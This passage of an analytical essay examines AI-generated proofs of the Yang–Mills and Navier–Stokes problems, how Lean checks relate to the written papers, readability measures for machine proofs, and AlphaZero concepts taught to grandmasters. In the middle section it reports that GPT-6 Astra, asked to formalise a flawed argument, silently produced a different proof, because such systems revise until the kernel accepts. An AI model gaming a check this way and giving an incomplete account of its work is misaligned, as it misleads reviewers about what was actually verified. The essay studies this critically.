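Two weeks later, in the committee's fourth statement (25 November), Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write its own stronger tests, which the submission passed, so the review had been more difficult than the verdict suggested.

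An existence theorem guarantees only the properties it lists. Suppose a theorem states that some prime is larger than 100. Its proof may use 101, but a reviewer can't conclude from the theorem that the prime ends in 1. A reviewer who needs that property must ask for a stronger theorem about the same number. The same seems to be true of OpenAI's submission, which constructed a theory with more of the required properties than its theorem stated.

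The fourth statement doesn't specify the tests. But other work on quantum field theory shows what a weak theorem could fail to rule out, and the official problem description suggests what a stronger one would require.

The simplest theory that could be mistaken for Yang–Mills is a free theory, in which particles pass through each other without interacting. In *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, discusses a project that proved in Lean that a free field satisfies five standard axioms for a quantum field theory. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms could therefore be proved using a theory with no forces. Even if the theory on the grid has forces, they can disappear in the limit, just as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are all positive but approach zero. Woit notes that this happens in four dimensions to a simple family of theories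 with a single field that acts on itself.

A reviewer could try to exclude free theories with a property of the bell curve. If φ is the value of a free field averaged over a small region, and its mean is zero, then

$$\langle\varphi^4\rangle=3\,\langle\varphi^2\rangle^2$$

If she required the theory to break this rule, the test would be too easy for Yang–Mills theory, because a theory of several kinds of light that don't interact with one another would also pass. The basic field depends on the arbitrary choices made at each point, so physicists measure combinations such as its squared strength, and the square of a bell-curve quantity breaks the rule even when nothing interacts. For example, if φ has mean 0 and variance 1, then φ² − 1 has mean 0 and variance 2, so the rule gives 12 for the average of its fourth power, but the true value is 60.

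The official description asks for something harder to imitate. At short distances, the theory's predictions must agree with asymptotic freedom, the discovery for which Gross shared his Nobel prize. For the pure theory of the strong force, the strength g of the interaction at a small distance r is approximately

$$g^2(r)\approx\frac{8\pi^2}{11\,\ln\!\left(1/\Lambda r\right)}$$

where Λ sets the scale of the theory. When Λr falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the logarithm doubles and g² halves. A free theory has no such interaction, and the electric force between charged particles grows stronger at short distances. The 11 would change for a different Yang–Mills theory, so a test based on this formula could also detect that somebody had built the wrong one. These are illustrations, and the committee may have used different tests.

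Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, thinks language models can carry out long arguments when the target is fixed and the criteria are clearly written down. He counts Yang–Mills as such a case. However, the committee's members had to write some of the criteria during the review, which suggests the criteria were less clear than he describes.

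### Is it half of the prize problem?

The day after the Lean code appeared, Woit objected that the theorem does not solve the existence half of the prize problem. He cited a passage in which Jaffe and Witten exclude "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms. In Woit's view, OpenAI proved existence in this weak sense and established nothing comparable to a mass gap.

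Compactness arguments use the fact that if the values in an infinite sequence stay within fixed bounds, some infinite selection of them converges to a limit. Suppose that as the grid gets finer, some average takes the values 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on forever. The full sequence has no limit, but the odd-numbered grids give 0.3 and the even-numbered ones give 0.7. In the same way, a mathematician who can show that all the averages stay within bounds can always select a sequence of grids that leads to some limiting theory. She may not know whether another selection would lead to a different theory, or much else about the one she has found.

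Woit's description fits the limitations acknowledged in the written proof. According to Head Topics, the paper includes a statement that it proves neither a mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit. Compactness arguments typically don't establish uniqueness.

The disagreement is therefore about the exception. If the committee's tests established enough about the limit, OpenAI's theorem might qualify. "Such as" could mean that other properties can substitute for a mass gap, but Woit evidently reads the passage more strictly, and he repeated his objection after the release of 25 November. Jaffe helped write the exclusion and also signed the committee's statements, whose title describes the work as a proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. But the statements of 3 and 25 November don't mention the prize. Witten's description of the result as a "very important milestone"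 doesn't settle how the passage applies either.

OpenAI went further in its announcement, saying that the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory is part of the prize problem and that its models had proved it. It did not mention the exclusion. Until someone shows that the exception applies, Woit has the stronger argument about the prize.

His broader charge, that the announcement was a publicity stunt, does not make the theorem unimportant. Jaffe and Witten also wrote that nobody knew of an interacting four-dimensional theory that satisfied reasonable axioms, and that even a finite-volume construction would be a major breakthrough. If the committee has read the Lean theorem correctly, OpenAI has at least made a large advance on what mathematicians could prove before.

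### QCD and the "completion of the Standard Model"

The committee's finding covers only pure Yang–Mills theory. The 1,147 pages also discuss a theory with quarks (QCD) and an SU(5) theory, which uses the symmetry of that name to combine the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. When Douglas and colleagues released this material on 25 November, they marked each remaining item as unassessed, listed the problems they knew of, and said that the release was not an endorsement. Woit found the accompanying notes on QCD and SU(5) highly incomplete.

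He also thinks that OpenAI's phrase "a unified completion of the Standard Model" is false. The SU(5) theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, so it doesn't explain how a single unified force separates into the different forces that physicists observe. Even the simplest complete version of SU(5), proposed in 1974, predicts that protons decay faster than experiments allow. Lean's kernel could accept every line of an SU(5) proof and the announcement could still be false, because "completion of the Standard Model" is a claim about nature.

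Woit's complaint about QCD is weaker. He notes that the material contains nothing about light pions, quark confinement, or protons and neutrons. Physicists would like to derive these from QCD, but a theory can exist before anyone has derived them from it. Their absence limits what the result explains but is no reason to think the existence proof is wrong.

Before the committee had assessed anything, the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), where Gross works, described the committee's task in terms similar to OpenAI's. The summary of KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* refers to a result on the existence of QCD and "completions of the Standard Model". A reader who later heard that the committee had accepted the proof could easily have thought it had accepted all of this.

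### Missing credit and a month of secrecy

The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. The fourth statement does not name that work, but both Mint and *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* trace the proof partly to Balaban. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries and made the expert groups responsible for crediting the researchers whose ideas the models had used. The committee therefore had to repair omissions in a text it did not fully understand, and it could not ask the text's authors where an idea came from.

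The argument over secrecy began as soon as OpenAI announced the result. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to "be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releases called for immediate publication. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. The Lean code remained private for 15 days after the announcement, and the written proof for 30. Keeping the written proof private after the code's release achieved little, because within hours people were using AI agents to write explanations from the code.

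Douglas and colleagues defended the delay on the grounds that the theorem had been too weak and the credit inadequate. They thought a short, fixed hold would let a group like theirs publish such material together with an account of what it establishes. They compared this hold to the few days that arXiv, the server where physicists post new papers, keeps submissions back while moderators examine them.

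One commenter on Woit's blog replied that the comparison would be fair only if arXiv published the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers while withholding the papers themselves. This is the stronger argument, because OpenAI had already publicised its claim when the committee's delay kept outside specialists from examining the result. Without the delay, they might have noticed the weak theorem, and they could have challenged the claims about the Standard Model a month earlier.

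The committee partly conceded the point. It wrote that a group that delays releases should not also set the policy for delaying them, and proposed an open discussion among physicists, perhaps under a professional society. Until that happens, it will release new material as it arrives. It has also received several other submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, which the submitters can publish whenever they like. The committee now plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help physicists understand the proofs.

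## Matching the written argument to the checked proof, and making it readable

The kernel checked the Lean proof of the Yang–Mills theorem, but not the 1,147 pages of prose published beside it. A correct Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written argument may still be wrong.

A reviewer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the prose. If she wants to learn why it is true, or to use one of the lemmas in her own work, she has to find out whether the written argument is the one Lean checked.

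### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof claims that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. Both claims are false. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does prove the theorem.

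Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the wrong argument into a Lean proof that compiles. The model instead found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only the request and the successful build could easily have concluded that Lean had confirmed the wrong argument.

A model may also replace a correct argument with a different one. Another of their theorems is that when a table of numbers symmetric about its diagonal is multiplied by itself, the sum of the result's diagonal entries is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal becomes zero, then adds the squares of the diagonal entries. Astra's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and added the squares of all the original entries. Both proofs are correct, but Lean did not check the change of coordinates in the written one.

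Bastounis and colleagues trace these substitutions to the way AI systems produce Lean proofs. A system revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and nothing checks whether the result still follows the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system can succeed only by departing from the written proof. A stronger system will therefore probably repair more errors without anyone noticing.

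### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous rather than as separate molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it can. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up, while the total energy stays finite. Keeping the force smooth is hard because the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations all become huge and must cancel almost exactly.

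The official prize problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one is enough. Under statements A and B, solutions always stay smooth. Under C and D, they can break down, in infinite space (C) or in a space that repeats periodically (D). OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D.

Nearly 100 OpenAI agents first spent about 50 hours solving the related Euler problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity. OpenAI then gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved others over from the remaining prize problems, and used Codex to combine the groups' most useful findings into new prompts. The agents reached a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, having sent 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then formalised it in Lean.

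According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But when Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean files, they found estimates that did not match, and describe two in detail.

#### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, y₁ and y₂, and averages zero. It solves the equation

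$$(\sqrt2-1)\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial y_1}+\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial y_2}=F$$

and bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) that give its frequency in the two directions. Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which is never zero for the waves in F but can be small. For example, it is about −0.03 for k = (12, −5) and 0.01 for k = (29, −12). The division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times its frequency |k|.

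Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies the wave by up to |k|ᵐ, again apart from a constant. In the other direction, a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F forces its waves to shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). The three effects combine to give

$$|k|^{m}\cdot|k|\cdot|k|^{-(m+4)}=|k|^{-3}$$

The number of waves with frequency near K grows in proportion to K, so the total behaves like the sum of K × K⁻³ = K⁻², and that sum is finite. The Lean proof uses a fifth derivative and gets |k|⁻⁴, which also has a finite sum, but the proof assumes more than necessary.

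So the paper's sharper bound appears to be correct. The Lean proof reaches its final theorem with the weaker bound, so the extra derivative does no harm there either. But a mathematician who needs the sharper bound for her own work can't cite the Lean theorem for it.

#### A different pressure bound

The other mismatch is in a lemma which shows that two solutions of the same fluid problem must have the same velocity. One step limits how much the difference in pressure can contribute near the edge of a region of size R. Let B measure the size of the velocity difference in that region, and A how sharply it varies there. The paper's bound is

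$$\frac{C}{R}\left[(B+1)B^{1/2}+R^{-3/4}B^{3/4}\right]$$

and the Lean bound is

$$C\left[(B^{1/2}+1)\left(\frac{A}{R}+\frac{1}{R^2}\right)+R^{-7/4}B^{3/4}\right]$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on R. The last terms agree, but A appears only in the Lean version. The paper has another inequality that limits B in terms of A. It does not limit A in terms of B, so a reader cannot use it to derive the paper's bound from Lean's.

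The arguments also differ. The paper uses a published theorem to estimate the pressure. The Lean proof instead uses an inequality that bounds a function by its derivative, which is how A enters. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

#### Does this put the proof in doubt?

Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

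That may well be true, but it supports the critics' main point. If there are two proofs, the kernel has checked only one, and the one in the 166-page paper still needs referees.

OpenAI could also reply that it promised only to formalise "the results presented in" the paper, which could mean just the main theorems, though a reader would probably expect the phrase to cover the lemmas too. The two examples were chosen because they fail to match the checked proof, so they cannot show how much of the paper does match it. Bastounis and colleagues think OpenAI's Euler paper very likely has similar problems, but they have made only a preliminary examination of it.

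### Why no translator can handle every text

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

Their proof starts from a textbook that defines a number badly. The book gives an equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 and defines N as the smallest whole number n for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers, including zero. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

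The remark is school algebra, but it refers to nothing if N does not exist. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. A translator could still define N with a Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set. By convention this function returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark as 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. This translation changes the remark's meaning, because r is undefined in the book.

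A faithful translator would have to find out whether N exists, and even an oracle that solves the halting problem would not always be enough. For any single n, the translator could ask the oracle whether a program that searches for solutions ever stops. If the program never stops, that n has no solution and N exists. But if every n has a solution, the translator would keep asking forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method using the oracle works for every equation with nine or more unknowns besides n. The problem gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

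The theorem rules out a translator that takes any text and always gives either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. It does not show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but programmers often prove that a particular program stops. A translator can also say that it does not know, or ask the author to prove that N exists, as a good referee would.

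The theorem doesn't explain the two Navier–Stokes mismatches either, since neither involves an undefined object. They arose because the system tested only whether the Lean proof compiled, and its developers could add other tests.

A Meta project better indicates how badly translation can go in practice. Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who examined the results. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but one critic who looked through them could not find any without a fatal error. Another found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results already in Mathlib. These are forum comments rather than a systematic audit, but they are hard to reconcile with Meta's claim.

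### How to match a paper to its Lean files

A reviewer can make the comparison one lemma at a time:

1. She lists every definition, lemma and numbered estimate in the paper, and asks the author to write the name of the matching Lean declaration beside each.
2. She compares the conditions and conclusions of each pair. She notes how many derivatives each uses, what each constant may depend on, and whether a claim holds always or almost always.
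3. She has Lean trace which declarations the main theorem depends on. In the Navier–Stokes files, Bastounis and colleagues found a pressure estimate that Lean had checked but that did not seem to be used in proving the main theorem.
4. She marks each step that has no counterpart, or only a weaker one, and referees it by hand.

For the examples above, her notes might look like this:

| Step in the written proof | What Lean proves | What to do |
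|---|---|---|
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² | Nothing that matches | Reject the step |
| Lemma 8.6, with m + 4 derivatives | The same bound with m + 5 | Check the sharper bound by hand, or use m + 5 and recheck the later steps |
| Pressure bound in terms of B | A bound that also involves A | Referee the written argument separately |

The first row shows why the steps should be small. If the reviewer compares only the final theorems, she will accept the wrong proof about the cubic, since its conclusion is true. Once she treats the factorisation as a separate claim, she finds that it has no counterpart in the Lean proof, because Lean cannot prove a false equation. When a lemma's written and Lean statements match, the kernel has confirmed that the lemma is true. The written proof of that lemma may still contain a mistake, but the mistake can't affect anything that relies only on the lemma's statement.

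An author could instead discard the original paper and have an AI system write a new one from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object, correctly, that somebody would then have to check the translation from Lean into prose. Starting from the proof still seems better, because the proof would be sound and any error in the new paper would be an error of explanation.

Coquand's proof checker *Unit* (2026) helps with part of this work. It has no tactics, so the user writes out the proof that the program checks. For each declaration, it reports which definitions it had to open (replace with their contents), and a reader can compare this list with the text. The checker should open nothing where the text cites a lemma, and should open X where the text says "by definition of X"; any other result needs an explanation.

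In one small example, Unit checks a proof that 3 can be reached from 0 by repeatedly adding one. The text uses the definition of "successor", but Unit also opens the definitions of 1, 2 and 3. This is harmless, because every reader knows that 1 is the successor of 0. In another case, the reports showed that a proof used two names for the same ring of polynomials.

Coquand has checked developments of up to 21,057 declarations in this way, but acknowledges that matching reports cannot prove that two arguments are the same. Even in the small example, the formal version of one lemma differed from the original text in a choice that no report could have detected. The method also requires an unusually detailed written proof, and somebody has to classify its steps by hand. Unit has its own language, so it does not directly help with OpenAI's Lean files.

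### Making a correct proof readable

A paper can match its Lean files and still be almost impossible to learn from. Digestion means turning a correct but opaque proof into an argument that specialists can follow, connect with what they know, and reuse. It brings a reader closer to what Terence Tao calls the "post-rigorous" stage, in which a mathematician thinks mainly in intuitions but can turn them into a rigorous argument. A reader at that stage can often fix a small error in a proof because she understands how the argument is meant to work.

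The unit distance result of May 2026, which refuted Erdős's conjecture about pairs of points one unit apart, shows what digestion can achieve. Erdős used square grids. In a large grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. With spacing 1/5 it has twelve, because a neighbour at distance 1 can be five grid steps away in a straight line, or three steps in one direction and four at a right angle to it (3² + 4² = 5²). With finer grids of this kind, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better.

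In an email quoted in Gary Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that mathematicians had to find the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and extract the important parts to write their shortened version. Thomas Bloom, who read the model's full output, suggested in a companion article that people had missed the counterexample because most of those who worked on the conjecture believed it and so tried to prove it. The model extended known techniques to disprove it, "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". This explanation may help mathematicians decide which other conjectures to doubt, and a kernel check could not have supplied it.

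The Navier–Stokes paper has been much harder to understand. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the paper could advance the field after "some serious re-writing" but does not teach mathematicians much for now. Both were speaking two weeks after the announcement, so these are early judgments of a long paper.

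#### Do theorems still need readers?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after its proof is published, because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, find simpler versions and use the result in their own work, where an error would probably cause trouble. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that machine-checked proofs of computer programs could earn this kind of trust, because the proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read.

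They underestimated how much people would trust a machine alone. Mathematicians became confident in the Navier–Stokes theorem within days, long before anyone had absorbed the proof. But many AI results come without a formal proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, several of which it has since retracted or amended. One senior mathematician tried to read the solution to a favourite problem and said he would have thrown it in the bin if he were a journal editor. Only about 42% of the collection's main results have Lean versions. For the rest, the old social process is still the main safeguard, and it cannot work on papers that experts find unintelligible.

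Mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty that the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration, signed in September by 25 Fields Medal winners, that solving problems is a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Much of the appeal of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was the hope that a proof would bring new methods for other problems.

#### Measuring waste in formal proofs

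Some of what makes a proof hard to read can be measured. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares about 26,000 proofs from 96 randomly chosen projects in OpenAI's library of 524 with 143,000 proofs from Mathlib, which people wrote and reviewed. Aryal compiled both sets against the same version of Mathlib and measured the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks, so differences in naming and layout did not affect the comparison.

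The measurements concern intermediate claims. If a proof uses the same 20-step argument three times, the author can prove it once, name it and refer to it, which saves nearly 40 steps. If the proof uses the argument only once, naming it makes the proof slightly longer.

For each proof, Aryal replaced every intermediate claim with its full argument. He then calculated how much shorter the result would become if every repeated piece worth naming appeared only once, and how much of this saving the author's own claims could achieve. Suppose a fully expanded proof has 1,000 steps, the author's claims reduce it to 800, and naming every repeated piece that is worth naming would reduce it to 500. Aryal measures savings on a logarithmic scale, so the author has achieved

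$$\frac{\log_2(1000/800)}{\log_2(1000/500)}\approx 32\%$$

of what was available. The real figures were:

| Proofs | Available saving achieved | The same, in proofs without automation | Longer with their intermediate claims than without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |

The middle column controls for tactics that generate long stretches of proof automatically. These stretches are often repetitive, and an author can't name the pieces inside them. Mathlib also has such proofs. Its proof that an 8 × 8 matrix has determinant 1 expands to 561,653 steps, and naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052. Removing such proofs narrows but does not close the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib. Aryal also compared proofs of similar length, and Mathlib did better in every group above 30 steps.

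The human research projects are a fairer comparison than Mathlib, because people wrote them to prove particular results and did not polish them for a library. OpenAI's proofs score lower than these projects too, though the projects' figures are less certain because they come from only two efforts.

The waste is smaller than it sounds from the percentages. Aryal's averages together imply that an OpenAI proof is about 11% longer than it would be if every repeated piece worth naming had a name, compared with about 2% for a Mathlib proof. An extra 11% is hardly enough to explain why specialists find the papers so difficult.

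None of this affects whether the theorems are true. An unnecessary claim does not invalidate a proof, and the kernel accepted the wasteful proofs as well as the economical ones. The measurements are about how easily people can read and reuse a proof, and they are imperfect even for that. In Mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used only once. Such a claim makes a proof longer, but it can give the reader a place to stop and check her understanding.

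Aryal's method also finds only exact repetitions. Mathematicians often notice that several different arguments are instances of one general idea, and they state that idea as a lemma. His measurements cannot detect a missing lemma like this, although finding one would probably help a reader more than removing the 11%. Someone has to recognise the idea that the arguments share, which is difficult when no mathematician has yet named it.

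## Translating and teaching a machine's concept

A concept that exists only as a pattern of numbers inside a trained network has no name, and the network may not produce any text that could explain it. AlphaZero, for example, outputs only chess moves and estimates of who will win. To learn from it, people have to work out its concepts from its moves and from the numbers it computes while choosing them.

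### Translating without a dictionary

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar task, which he called radical translation, in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist arrives among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows, and nobody can interpret for him. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". He then asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions, some with rabbits and some without, and notes whether people agree. If they also agree when a squirrel passes, he revises his guess.

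A linguist translating an unknown language starts from cases that both he and the speakers can recognise, proposes a translation, and tests it on new cases. Quine argued that several translations can pass every such test. "Gavagai" might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a moment in a rabbit's life, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but he would first have to translate "same", and he could keep any of the three meanings by adjusting that translation.

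Quine concluded that when rival translations fit the evidence equally well, no fact makes one of them correct. A reviewer doesn't have to accept that conclusion. If two translations of a machine's concept agree on every case she will meet, she can use either, and if they differ somewhere, she can look for a case that separates them. Suppose a number inside a chess program rises whenever the program's plan is to push the pawns in front of its own king. The number might track gaining space or exposing the king. She can test this by checking whether it also rises when pawns gain space on the other side of the board.

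Unlike the linguist, she can also test a network on thousands of positions and read or change the numbers inside it. AlphaZero offers plenty of shared cases to start from. McGrath and colleagues showed in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

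In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. The network processes each position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, and its final outputs are a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Layer 19, one of the later layers, produces 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, which is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying every number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The method assumes that the network stores concepts as weighted sums, so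 it misses any stored in another way.

To find the weights, the researchers compare a line of play that the search preferred with one that it rejected. They look for the simplest set of weights v that gives the preferred line a higher score after every move:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small sets most weights to zero. As written, the formula would set all of them to zero, because that satisfies every condition, so the program presumably required the preferred line to score higher than the rejected one by some margin.

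In an invented case with only three numbers, the preferred line leads to (4, 2, 1) and the rejected one to (3, 2, 3). In a second comparison, they lead to (5, 1, 6) and (4, 4, 4). The preferred line's first number is one higher both times. Its second number is equal once and lower once, and its third is lower once and higher once. If the required margin is 1, the simplest solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which puts all the weight on the first number.

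The real comparisons used lines of 5 or 10 moves, and the rejected lines branched off at several points. The researchers left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) first tested the method on concepts that people already have, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier and longer version of the study. The directions for concepts such as "there is a queen on the board" correctly ordered 99% of new pairs of positions. For concepts from the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety, the figure was 76%, compared with about half for a random direction. When the researchers pushed the network's numbers along the directions for strategic themes, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those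 themes, which suggests that the network uses the directions to choose moves.

Finding a direction is weak evidence that a new concept exists. A direction has 16,384 adjustable weights and must meet at most a few dozen conditions, so some direction will almost always fit, even if the preferred lines have nothing in common. The researchers therefore needed ways to discard directions that fit by chance.

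### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. The researchers collect positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student is a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They train the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and test it on the rest.

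A student could improve just by copying a stronger player, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and found the main directions in which the numbers varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the human directions and, separately, from AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's.

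For example, suppose the concept is (3, 4), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 3 but misses the 4, so its error is 4² = 16. AlphaZero's direction can reproduce the 4 but misses the 3, so its error is 3² = 9. The novelty score is the difference, 16 − 9 = 7. The researchers kept a concept only if its score stayed positive however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

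A positive score means a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than the sampled human games. Grandmasters may still know the idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or they may reject it for practical reasons. Schut and colleagues concede that judging novelty is partly subjective, since any new chess idea will resemble some known ones.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won world titles of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts. According to Schut and colleagues, the players first spent two hours choosing moves in puzzles, then an hour studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a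 concept.

The researchers used puzzle positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose a different move, and where AlphaZero's evaluation matched the results when it played the position out against itself. They did not require one move to be clearly best.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
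|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 matches both the table's stated gain of 6% and the percentages in the earlier version. Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, the player developed a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king and then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. Grandmasters already know how to provoke a weakness, but the player called AlphaZero's use of the idea "clever". This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

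Nobody can be sure what the player learned. The researchers describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses, but admit that their words may not capture it. They also drew a graph linking the new concepts to human ones that tend to occur in the same positions, but it contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means. Several of Quine's rival translations would probably fit the eight puzzles that a player saw for each concept.

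The study also overstates the precision of its result. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Because scores change by whole puzzles and the total gain was 11, that split implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero, which is still encouraging but less conclusive than the reported standard error suggests.

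A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group that studied something else. The players may have improved because they had got used to the format, or because the lesson taught them to look for quiet and unnatural moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they always look for such moves. A study of four people without a control group can't settle the question. Chess also made the players' answers unusually easy to mark, because a program far stronger than they were supplied the correct moves.

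### New words for language models

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines will need new words for each other's concepts. One reason is that a familiar label can hide differences between a machine's concept and the human one. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new label would have reminded people that the unit probably differed from what they mean by sentiment.

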